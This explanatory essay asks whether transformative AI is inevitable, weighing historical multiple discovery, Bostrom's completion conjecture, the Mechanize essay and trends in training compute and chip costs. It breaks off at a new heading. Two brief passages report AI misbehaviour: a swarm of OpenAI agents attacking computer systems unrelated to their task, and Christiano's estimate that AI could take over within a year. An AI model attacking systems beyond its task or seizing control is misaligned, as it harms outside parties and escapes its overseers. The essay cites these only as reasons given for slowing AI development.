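# Is the arrival of transformative AI inevitable?

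## What does it mean to call transformative AI inevitable?

Transformative AI is any future artificial intelligence that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Karnofsky defined it this way in 2016 in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, and the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has used the term since then. Karnofsky wanted a more inclusive term than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities). An AI product could reach hundreds of millions of people and still change the economy and society far less than steam power and factories did. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

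Arguments about when such AI will arrive usually start from two quantities, training compute and algorithmic progress. Developers train an AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model does well on its training data, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, as methods improve. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If a developer uses four times as much training compute as a predecessor, and its methods need only a third as much for the same result, it has twelve times the effective compute.

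Both quantities have grown for years, and whoever builds transformative AI stands to gain a great deal. Some people conclude that it is inevitable.

### Three claims in one word

Calling transformative AI "inevitable" can mean at least three things. The eventual-arrival claim is that it will be built at some point if technological civilisation continues. The fixed-schedule claim is that no feasible decision would change the date of arrival by much. The fixed-manner claim is that no feasible decision would much change who builds it, in what form or under what rules.

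The end of the British Empire illustrates how an outcome can be inevitable without happening on a fixed schedule. Keller, a self-described technodeterminist, argues in *Water Above the Ocean* that the colonies were bound to leave because a small country could not pay to run so large an empire forever. But America left quickly, Canada and Australia left in slow stages, and India's independence displaced millions of people and cost hundreds of thousands of lives. The telephone illustrates how the date can be fixed even when the manner is not. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical designs on the same day in 1876. If Bell had given up that morning, the telephone would have arrived at about the same time, but someone else would have owned the patent.

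The way transformative AI arrives could also be fixed without its date being fixed. If only one design for a machine works, a delay changes when people build it but not its design.

Writers on AI often assert one of these claims and deny another without saying so. *OpenAI's Latest Model Shows AGI Is Inevitable. Now What?* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Salib, 2024) took the o3 model's 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, as a sign that AGI was certain to come. It then urged Congress to write rules for AGI's arrival, which makes sense only if how AGI arrives is still undecided.

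### Comparing two dates

The fixed-schedule claim is that no decision-maker has much control over when transformative AI arrives. A decision-maker's control is the gap between the arrival date given what they actually do and the date if they instead took the feasible option that would move it furthest. Since nobody knows either date, in practice one compares two forecasts, such as the median date under each decision.

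How long a decision to stop would delay transformative AI depends heavily on who makes it. A researcher who resigns may delay it by days, or not at all if a colleague takes over the work. A laboratory that stops training new models delays it by roughly its lead over the next laboratory. The delay one government could cause depends on how much of the world's computing power and talent it governs, and the delay all the major governments could cause together depends on whether they can make an agreement and enforce it. Each larger actor can do whatever the smaller ones inside it can do, so it can cause at least as long a delay. Proving that a resignation would cause no delay therefore does little to show that a treaty would cause none.

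This definition depends heavily on the word "feasible", and an earlier analysis of historical inevitability helps explain why. *Inevitability in History*, by the philosopher Monroe Beardsley (1971), examines what historians mean when they write that one event made a later one inevitable, using the example of the Tet offensive of 1968 and the withdrawal of American troops from Vietnam that began the next year. The historian must mean that after the offensive, and because of it, nothing that opponents of withdrawal had the power to do would have prevented it. The historian cannot mean that the troops would have gone home whatever anyone did, because somebody had to want the withdrawal and order it. Similarly, AI will have willing builders, so calling it inevitable means claiming that those who want to stop or slow them cannot.

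On Beardsley's account, an action is within your power if you would have performed it had you tried. A treaty that governments could conclude and enforce if they tried is therefore feasible, even if they are very unlikely to try. People who call an outcome inevitable often conclude that others can't prevent it because they won't. Beardsley noticed a related habit among historians, who ignore illegal or violent actions without saying so and thus make history look more inevitable than it was. If "feasible" means only what current politics allows, the fixed-schedule claim becomes close to a truism.

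He also pointed out that a single well-established counterfactual is enough to refute a claim of inevitability, though he admitted that such counterfactuals are hard to find. He distinguished prevention from delay, since he could see how the withdrawal might have happened later than it did, but not how anyone could have prevented it. To refute the claim that transformative AI must eventually arrive, one would have to show that it could be prevented, but showing that it could be delayed is enough to refute the claim that it must arrive on a fixed schedule.

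In *Historical contingency*, a philosophical paper, necessity comes in degrees, and an outcome is more necessary the less sensitive it is to initial conditions. On that view, there is no sharp line between a small delay and a large one, and we have to judge a delay by what people would do with the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on making the models safe. By that standard, a year or two is a large delay, even though it would hardly show in a history of the century.

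### Overdetermination

An outcome is overdetermined when it has several sufficient causes, so that removing one does not prevent it. For example, if two people throw stones at a window at the same moment, the glass would still have broken had either held back. People who call AI inevitable often think of laboratories in this way, so that if one stopped, another would still build it.

Laboratories, however, would not all develop transformative AI at the same time. Suppose three of them are on course to do so in March 2030, November 2030 and June 2032. Stopping the first delays arrival by eight months, stopping the first two delays it by 27 months, and stopping all three delays it until a fourth succeeds. Arrival stays overdetermined as long as another laboratory is on course, but the date moves each time one is stopped. Overdetermination is therefore good evidence for eventual arrival but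 rather weak evidence for a fixed schedule, unless the other laboratories are very close behind the first.

The causes also have to be independent of one another. If all three laboratories buy their chips from the same factory, closing the factory stops all three.

### The technological completion conjecture

The most careful general statement of the view that technologies eventually arrive is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He reasons that people will eventually reach a neglected capability, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

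Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that even endless effort would not achieve it. Or people might be able to develop some technology but never do so, even though research in general continues. A permanent ban on advanced AI while other science went on would be an example of the second. Even if the conjecture is true, it would imply nothing about AI if civilisation collapsed or gave up research altogether, because it applies only if research continues.

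Bostrom's conjecture includes no date. He allows that the choice of which research to fund can bring a capability sooner, and that if history were re-run, the industrial revolution might come at a very different time, or not at all, with a slow trickle of invention in its place. He adds that obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so a system left unused in a laboratory would not qualify. Concluding from the conjecture that transformative AI will arrive therefore requires a further premise, that people will want to use it badly enough.

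### The Mechanize essay

*The future of AI is already written*, an essay from October 2025, supplies that premise and comes closer than any other to asserting all three claims at once. Matthew Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote it for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives will lead humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way" whatever it chooses now.

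Part of their evidence is that independent inventors have often come up with the same thing at about the same time. They see the same pattern in AI. From the revenue of the chip company Nvidia, they infer that the computing power needed to train a model at the level of GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. If invention follows that closely on its preconditions, there is little room for human choice. Still, two years is the upper end of the delay that Amodei thinks would matter, and the computing power was available in 2020 because people had earlier decided to pay for it.

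The essay's discussion of how transformative AI will arrive is mostly about one choice, between AI agents that take over whole jobs and AI tools that help people do them. It compares two ways to clean rooms. A worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Because full automation scales in this way, the essay predicts that competition will select it. This argument is about the form AI will take and doesn't settle who builds the machines. The essay also concedes that societies may manage to regulate the use of a transformative technology or delay it.

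Matthew Barnett and colleagues also concede that the date can change. They write that barriers "only delay the inevitable" and that the one real choice left is "whether to hasten" the change or wait for others. Their essay ends by inviting engineers to help accelerate it, which would be pointless if the schedule were strictly fixed. So they assert outright that transformative AI will eventually arrive, and they come close to saying that the way it arrives is fixed too.

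In *Technocalvinism*, Drago objects that the thesis narrows as the argument proceeds. It begins with technology in general and ends with technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. This lets the authors exclude nuclear power, which had substitutes, and human cloning, whose benefits would take decades to appear. Drago calls the result unfalsifiable, because any technology people fail to develop can be reclassified as not having been decisive. This criticism of the general law seems right. It is weaker against the claim about AI, because the authors say in advance that they expect AI to confer a decisive advantage. That prediction would fail if the major economies held back anyway.

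### The argument, premise by premise

The case for a fixed schedule needs five premises. Each could turn out to be false.

1. Computing power keeps growing. A feasible decision that would hold the growth of training compute well below its trend for several years would refute this.
2. Algorithms keep improving. This would fail if progress slowed sharply once particular groups of researchers, or the computers they experiment on, were taken away.
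3. The payoff is overwhelming. The premise is false if the costs and dangers to the builders themselves rival the gains, or if some safer substitute offers most of the same benefit.
4. The actors are replaceable. One laboratory, supplier or country whose withdrawal would set the date back by years is a counterexample.
5. No coalition can hold. An agreement that the major governments could reach, verify and keep for years would refute it.

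If all five premises hold, effective compute will reach whatever level transformative AI requires at about the same time, no matter which feasible decisions people make. The first two give little support on their own. Chips and algorithms improve because people pay for the work, so the trend shows what happens while the spending lasts. The claim that computing power will grow whatever anyone decides also depends on the last three premises, which are that the payoff will keep attracting money, that someone will replace anyone who drops out, and that nobody can organise a general halt. Most of the disagreement is therefore about those three.

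Amodei put those three into a single paragraph of *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He called the creation of powerful AI "probably inevitable" from the moment humanity invented the transistor, and perhaps from the control of fire. If one company does not build it, he wrote, others will do so "nearly as fast", and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, because the technology has economic and military value and there is no means of enforcing a halt. "Nearly as fast" still leaves a gap, and the fourth premise is about the size of that gap. Frazier and colleagues offer one measure of it: within two years of GPT-3's launch in 2020, open models had matched or beaten it. But the teams that built those models already knew from GPT-3 that the approach could work. Testing the fourth premise requires an estimate of how long they would have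 taken without OpenAI's example, which is harder to say.

The role of the fifth premise depends on the claim. A coalition that held for ten years would disprove the claim that transformative AI will arrive on a fixed schedule, but not the claim that it will arrive eventually. To disprove eventual arrival, the coalition would have to hold for as long as technological civilisation lasts.

In January Amodei also called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", though he thought that denying chips to autocracies could give democracies a few years' buffer. By September he was calling for a slower pace, with a first step that Anthropic would take alone, a second that needed the whole industry and a third that needed governments around the world. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated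 to their task. Both are reasons to want a slowdown more, but they don't bear on whether rivals would carry on without Anthropic. This is some evidence that his January view of what was possible depended partly on a judgement of what people were willing to do.

### Short forecasts are conditional

AI forecasts moved to much earlier dates in late 2026, and a near date is easily mistaken for a fixed one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* is the best-known example, published by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) on 10 November for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, meaning, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it with no human researchers than have a team of the best humans without it. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

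The forecast for 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so it leaves open what the date would be if somebody decided to slow down. The forecasters plainly think a slowdown could make the date later, because the same post urges an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

Their forecast had also moved a long way in under three months. In August even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. They were swayed most by the evaluation group METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing, from which they worked out that AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Their own model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at under 4%. A revision like this shows how uncertain the date is. But how sure forecasters are of the date is a separate matter from whether anyone, such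 as a government, could delay it by several years.

*Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a similar combination of views from Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend). Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months at the present pace, and he wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better.

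## Were past inventions bound to be made when they were?

The main historical evidence that inventions were bound to be made when they were is multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same discovery or invention. If strangers in different countries repeatedly do this in the same year, the obvious explanation is that the prerequisites had just become available and someone was going to make the discovery.

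*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The two sociologists concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist, whoever happens to be working on it. For example, six men each claimed to have independently applied electric power to railways, and Ogburn and Thomas thought the electric railway was bound to follow once railways and electric motors existed. By 1961 another sociologist, Robert Merton, had 261 cases. He proposed that every discovery is in principle a multiple, meaning one that several people would make independently, so the discoveries that need explaining are those made by only one person. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, part of his evidence was that other scientists later repeated many of the discoveries that were still unknown when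 Henry Cavendish, who had made them, died. Merton (1963) added that people kept rediscovering multiple discovery itself, among them lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists.

Matthew Barnett and colleagues rely on three well-known examples. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each worked out how to make aluminium by passing a current through its oxide dissolved in molten cryolite, the method smelters still use. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain built jet engines independently and first ran them within about a year of each other in the late 1930s. The third example is the telephone, for which Bell and Gray filed on the same day. The legal scholar Lemley points out in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that the patent office recorded Bell's application as the fifth filing of that day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth, and that Bell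 had not yet got a telephone to work.

In each case, if one inventor had taken up another trade, the world would have had the invention at nearly the same time.

### Civilisations out of contact

Hall and Héroult could draw on the same published science, so civilisations that had no contact are a better test. They too show striking parallels. Matthew Barnett and colleagues write that when the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they met a people who had developed separately for over 10,000 years and who also had irrigation, street grids, a concept of zero, currency and a hereditary nobility.

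The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2009), in *Progression of the Inevitable*, collected many more parallels. The archaeologist John Rowe listed 60 innovations common to the ancient Mediterranean and the high Andes, including round bronze mirrors with handles and boards for counting with pebbles. Another archaeologist, John Troeng, catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that arose separately in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in East Asia and Australia, 22 of which also arose in the Americas. Kelly compared the order in which the innovations appeared in each region and found a correlation of 0.93 across the first three regions and 0.85 across all four, including the Americas.

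These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Troeng catalogued only innovations that had appeared in all three regions, which leaves out everything that one region invented and another did not. Some of the order was nearly unavoidable, since people must learn to make thread before they can weave cloth, though Kelly notes that other regularities, such as metalwork always following pottery, have no such simple reason. Most importantly, the correlations measure only the order of inventions, so two continents could go through the same 53 steps in the same order thousands of years apart and still correlate perfectly.

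The wheel shows how far apart the dates can be. People in the Old World had it by about 3000 BCE. When the Spanish reached Mexico some 4,500 years later, they found roads but no carts or potter's wheels, although the Mesoamericans knew the principle and put wheels on toys. A common explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago replies that they could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the llamas' backs. Kelly cites the missing wheel as evidence that people in the Americas had not borrowed their other inventions from the Old World. It is good evidence of that, but also a large exception to the rule that inventions follow promptly when people have the ingredients.

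### How many discoveries does everyone miss?

Historians can't count the discoveries that nobody made. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tried to estimate how many there were from the number that one person made and the number that several people made independently.

He used the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events coincide. A standard example is the number of Prussian officers killed by horse kicks each year. Suppose each possible discovery has, on average, *m* independent discoverers in some period. The probability that exactly *k* people make it is m^k · e^(−m) / k!, so the probability that nobody makes it (*k* = 0) is e^(−m).

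| Average number of discoverers (*m*) | Nobody makes it | One person does | Two or more do | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

If *m* were 1, people would miss more than a third of the discoveries they could have made. Yet 42% of known discoveries would be multiples, so a historian might well conclude that discoveries are inevitable. Even when 69% of known discoveries are multiples, people still miss one possible discovery in seven.

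Simonton's *Select Publication Abstracts* summarises papers from 1978 to 1986 in which the distribution accounts for almost all the variation in the historical lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. The fit implies that people miss over a third of possible discoveries, which puts *m* at about 1.1 or less. Simonton (2018) argues in *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?* that if the times made a discovery inevitable, many people should make it at once, and discoveries with five or six independent discoverers should be common. In fact, discoveries made independently by two people outnumber those made by three or more.

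Kelly draws the opposite conclusion from the same fit. He reasons that if chance decides who finds what, then discoverers are interchangeable, as one would expect if the discoveries were going to be made anyway. The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because discoverers can be interchangeable even if all of them miss many discoveries.

The figure of a third is shaky, however, because it comes from extending a curve to a point where nobody has data. Simonton built six computer simulations of discovery, adding complications such as researchers hearing of one another's successes and failures. All six produced the same pattern of pairs and triplets, but their estimates of how many discoveries everyone missed differed. The main difficulty is that once news of a discovery is out, nobody else can make it independently, so a shortage of co-discoverers may only mean that news travels fast.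 Simonton reports that the average gap between duplicates fell from about 86 years in the sixteenth century to about two in the twentieth, and he thinks faster communication may explain the drop.

### Counting whole populations

Lists like Merton's are also limited because their compilers looked for duplicates without counting the discoveries that only one person made. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists show that several people can have the same idea, but not how often this happens. He reviews studies that start with a whole population of projects, papers or patents and count the duplicates in it.

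| Population | Sign of a duplicate | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Research projects of 1,947 academics in 1966 | Somebody else got there first | About 2.5% per project |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Two teams independently worked on closely related proteins | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Several papers introduced the term in the same year | 5.6% |
| US patents, from disputes decided in 1998–2014 | The patent office had to decide who invented first | 0.02% |
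| US patents issued in 1999–2007 | Examiners cited the patent against a later application, which then failed | Up to 8% over a decade |

The protein figure is probably the most reliable. Biologists in that field submit almost every structure they solve to a shared databank before they publish it, so researchers could see when two teams had been doing the same work. Clancy gets the academics' figure by doubling the 1.2% who reported that somebody had already beaten them to their current project, on the assumption that the average project is half finished. He thinks the 5.6% is too high, since one author may have written several of the papers. The 8% is less reliable still, because it could include people who copied a patent and tried to get the copy past the examiners, and it leaves out anyone who searched the records and gave up.

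Clancy then estimates how long a discovery would be delayed if its discoverer dropped the idea. If somebody else has a 2 to 3% chance of making it in any given year, the chance that nobody has made it 20 years later is 54 to 67%, and the average wait is 33 to 50 years. But important problems attract more people. Protein structures that two teams solved separately collected 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the others, and the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance for an important discovery is 10%, a figure Clancy picks for illustration, the chance of a 20-year gap falls to 12% and the average wait to ten years. Walter Isaacson, Einstein's biographer, guessed that relativity would have taken at least ten years longer without Einstein. Clancy thinks the discoveries that depend most on one person are those whose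 importance nobody sees beforehand, because so few people are trying to make them.

For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter took about 190 important inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and searched the history of each for independent rivals. For 105 of them, or 55%, he found that someone else had at least plausibly described the invention or seriously attempted it. Julius Lilienfeld, for example, patented a transistor in 1926 that he almost certainly could not have built with the materials of the day. For 72, or 38%, someone else had succeeded or nearly succeeded. The share of successes varied little between fields such as chemistry and electrical engineering. Potter had to make judgement calls about who had copied whom, and he generally trusted historians who called two efforts independent.

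These rates are far higher than for ordinary patents, as one would expect if important problems attract more inventors. Still, 118 of the 190 inventions have no known second success, and the timeline includes only inventions that somebody made. If Potter's 38% came from a Poisson process, *m* would be about 0.9 and people would have missed about 41% of comparable inventions. That estimate has the same weakness as Simonton's and is probably too high, because news of a first success discourages rivals, but it is well above zero.

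### Inventions that came late

An invention came late if people could have made it sooner, and the best proof that they could have is that somebody did. Gregor Mendel worked out the laws of heredity from his pea plants in 1865, but his work had little effect. In 1900 three scientists rediscovered the laws within weeks of one another, and the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber argued that they "could have been discovered only then". Simonton answers that Mendel had already discovered them 35 years earlier. Long gaps between independent discoveries of the same thing are not rare. In one study of such discoveries, all the discoverers succeeded within a single year in only a fifth of cases, and in more than a third the last came at least a decade after the first.

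Drago gives examples of much longer gaps. Greek craftsmen built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything similarly complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

More recently, wars and borders have kept scientists apart. Clancy writes that during the First World War, scientists on each side cited the other side's papers 85% less than before, and their choice of topics diverged further each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans hardly worked on. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for 20 years, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, when he learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on similar problems. Still, the sudden arrival of Soviet work after 1990 had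 little effect on the number of mathematics papers or how often people cited them. Clancy suggests that perhaps the most important ideas had already crossed the border, or both sides had found them independently.

### Do the paths converge?

People who have replied to the Mechanize essay disagree about whether such differences eventually disappear. *Human agency at stake*, a blog post, argues that they do. It answers a colleague's argument that a few people and events have such outsized effects that technological histories diverge. One of its examples is a navigable submarine that Cornelis Drebbel built in 1620. Drebbel had no engine and no way to keep a crew breathing for long, and it took almost two centuries for submarines to see combat. Another example is writing, where traditions as different as clay tablets and East Asian calligraphy have converged on digital text. But the post concedes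 that how long the divergence lasts depends on circumstances. This is compatible with an invention eventually arriving, but not with its arriving on a fixed schedule.

Kelly comes close to saying that the idea for an invention arrives on a fixed schedule, but he denies that its form is fixed. He thinks the electric light bulb was inevitable in roughly the period when it appeared, but that a bulb with a filament of carbonised bamboo was not. His best evidence is from the Second World War, when six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States separately derived the four-factor formula, which physicists use to work out whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. The teams wrote the formula differently and differed on how important it was. Only two used it in their experiments, and one of those built the bomb. But all six had started from the same news, the discovery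 of nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, so they are not six independent cases.

Drago argues that deliberate decisions can bring a technology about sooner than the market would. Governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels, and the United States put people on the moon long before any market would have paid for it. He sees AI the same way. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, when secrecy would have been more profitable, and donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return. Drago believes that choices like these have brought general AI decades closer. "Decades" is hard to believe, because another laboratory might well have found a similar design within a few years. The moon landing is a better example of a decision changing when something happened, because it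 took a national budget and no other country had repeated it fifty years later.

In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects more generally that the essay leaves out the possibility that people will get better at acting together. He grants that humanity is not a well-coordinated agent now, but says a civilisation that acted deliberately could choose among the available technologies. Keller responds to the essay's image of a stream running to the valley floor by pointing out that a lot of water sits in mountain lakes and glaciers, some of it for a very long time.

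### Replacing an inventor and stopping a society

A multiple is a kind of natural experiment. Without Hall, Héroult would still have been there in 1886, with the same published chemistry, the same supply of electricity and the same buyers for cheap metal. Multiples are therefore good evidence that the inventors of important things are replaceable, often within a few years. This supports the fourth premise of the case for a fixed schedule for individuals, but AI laboratories are fewer and much larger, and may be harder to replace.

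A law or treaty could have applied to both Hall and Héroult. Neither France nor the United States banned the process, so the events of 1886 can't show what would have happened if both had. Ten independent inventors would be no better evidence on this than two if a single decision could stop all ten. Independent inventions of the same thing therefore don't support the fifth premise, that no coalition can hold.

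The evidence about whole societies is thinner, but it counts against a fixed schedule. Separate societies have reached the same invention decades or even millennia apart. Most of those gaps came from neglect or isolation rather than deliberate refusal. As far as anyone knows, for example, no Aztec ruler considered the cart and rejected it. The gaps show that the date of an invention can depend heavily on the society, and the moon landing shows that a government can deliberately bring a date forward. It is harder to tell whether governments can hold back something their rivals badly want, and the evidence for that has to come from cases where people tried.

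## Does the supply of computing power grow whatever anyone decides?

The steady growth of computing power looks like the most dependable part of the case that transformative AI will arrive on a fixed schedule. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates in *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, and the cost of training a leading model has risen 3.5-fold a year.

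Training compute can grow because chips get cheaper or because developers spend more on them. Chips might keep getting cheaper without any special effort, but somebody has to approve a bigger budget. The first premise, that computing power keeps growing, therefore depends on how much of the growth comes from each.

### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

Growth factors multiply, so we compare their contributions on a log scale. If training compute grows by a factor *G* each year and operations per dollar by a factor *h*, cheaper hardware accounts for ln *h* / ln *G* of the growth. For example, if *G* = 4.5 and *h* = 1.4, the share is 0.34 / 1.50, or about 22%. The other 78% comes from larger budgets, longer training runs and better use of the chips.

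Epoch AI's current figures put *h* at 25%, and two groups at MIT give other estimates. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers the data-centre chips that Nvidia, the dominant supplier, released from the mid-2000s to 2025. Their performance per dollar rose 40.8% a year in 16-bit arithmetic, the low-precision kind that developers commonly use to train AI. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses the slightly lower figure for each year's fastest chip.

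| Estimates used | Training compute, per year | Operations per dollar, per year | Spending, per year | Share from cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 5× | 1.49× | 3.5× | 25% |
| Epoch AI for training compute, Del Sozzo and colleagues for chips | 5× | 1.41× | not estimated | 21% |
| Fogelson and colleagues | 4.1× | 1.36× | 3.0× | 22% |

Epoch AI's rate for spending would explain 78% of the growth. Added to the 25% from hardware, this comes to slightly more than 100% because the estimates cover different years. Fogelson and colleagues got their spending figure by dividing the other two, so it is not a separate measurement. The uncertainty is also wider than the table suggests, since hardware's share could be anywhere from 17 to 37% if we take the ends of Epoch AI's intervals that are least and most favourable to it. Even at 37%, most of the growth comes from something other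 than cheaper chips. At 49% a year, chips take four years to become five times better value, while training compute has been growing fivefold every year.

The growth can also be divided by what developers physically changed. Epoch AI found that each year since 2018, large training runs have used 1.69 times as many chips, lasted 1.53 times as long and run on chips 1.41 times as fast. On a log scale, the additional chips account for about 41% of the growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. Developers may also have got about 10% more of each chip's theoretical speed each year, but that estimate uses data from only 22 models.

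Buying more chips is an investment decision, and so is running them for longer, since the developer could have used them for something else. Using faster chips is partly an investment decision too, because they cost more. The launch price of Nvidia's fastest data-centre chip rose 22.7% a year between 2007 and 2025, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

Even performance per dollar depends on the price a seller chooses. Google gets its own AI chips at close to cost, and by Epoch AI's figures its TPU v6e delivers about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, which sells at a high margin. If Nvidia halved its margin, performance per dollar would jump without any technical progress. The 49% trend is also an average over very uneven years. Performance per dollar improved by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's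 Blackwell generation.

The supply of chips has also responded strongly to demand. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth was faster in 2023 because these products persuaded investors to spend.

But no single buyer controls that spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the five developers with the most AI computing power probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Chips that one company doesn't want can go to another. In 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year. A laboratory that stops training may therefore leave more chips for its rivals. A decision that covered all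 the buyers would be different, because nobody would be left to take the chips.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

If spending stopped growing, would chips still get cheaper? Two old rules of thumb give different answers.

Moore's law began as an observation by Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, who noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Researchers now use the name for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year. If *t* is time in years, the cost of one unit is

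c(t) = A · e^(−rt)

where *A* is the starting cost and *r* the rate of decline. Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright, who wrote in 1936 about the cost of building aeroplanes. It relates cost to *x*, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

c(x) = B · x^(−w)

Here *B* is the cost of the first unit and *w* measures how quickly cost falls with experience. Each doubling of *x* lowers cost by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−w), which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) calls the learning rate.

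Wright's law and Moore's law give the same falling costs if total production grows exponentially. Substituting x = x₀ · e^(gt) into Wright's law gives c = B · x₀^(−w) · e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with *r* = *wg*. A graph of falling costs then can't show whether the cause was time or production.

Wright's law and Moore's law predict different costs when buyers cut back. Suppose the 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar came entirely from experience. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, so *w* would be ln 1.49 / ln 3, or about 0.36, and each doubling of total production would cut cost by 22%. Suppose also that buyers add as much computing power each year as they did in 2025. The total would double in 18 months, double again in another three years, and double a third time in another six. After four and a half years, cost would have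 fallen by 40% under Wright's law and 83% under Moore's law. If buyers stopped altogether, cost would stop falling under Wright's law but keep falling under Moore's law.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these and several other laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. They fitted each law to the data up to a past date, then measured its error in forecasting later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The two were close because production of almost everything in the data had grown roughly exponentially. Annual production rarely fell much, so the comparison provides little evidence about what happens when it does.

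Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, reached a similar result with 51 products. They argue that Moore's law is just as good for forecasting business as usual, but that Wright's law is the one to use for judging a policy, provided that experience causes costs to fall. But falling prices also lead people to buy more, so the same pattern could appear even if experience did not reduce costs. They also cite research in which costs kept falling exponentially even where experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially, which counts in favour of Moore's law.

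A better test needs demand that changes for reasons unrelated to cost. The Second World War provided one, because battlefield needs drove demand for American weapons, and production rose sharply and then fell. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) used 152 monthly records of labour productivity in ships, aircraft and vehicles, and the costs of more than 500 military products. It found that experience and the passage of time accounted for roughly equal parts of the fall in costs.

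Ford's M-20 armoured car shows how to separate the effect of accumulated production from the effect of time. Ford began making it in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut production steeply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling in line with the total number Ford had built. An earlier study of the B-17 bomber had found that productivity stopped improving when Boeing scaled down production, but this did not hold across the larger set of products.

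The half of the fall in costs associated with the passage of time may also have depended on spending. It includes every cause other than experience with the particular product, such as knowledge from other industries, which were also working at full capacity in 1943. The study also found large differences between products, so an even split is only a rough guide to AI chips. Still, the study is the best available evidence of how a change in demand affects costs, and it suggests that a cut in purchases would slow the fall in chip prices without stopping it.

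### Did the chip industry plan Moore's law?

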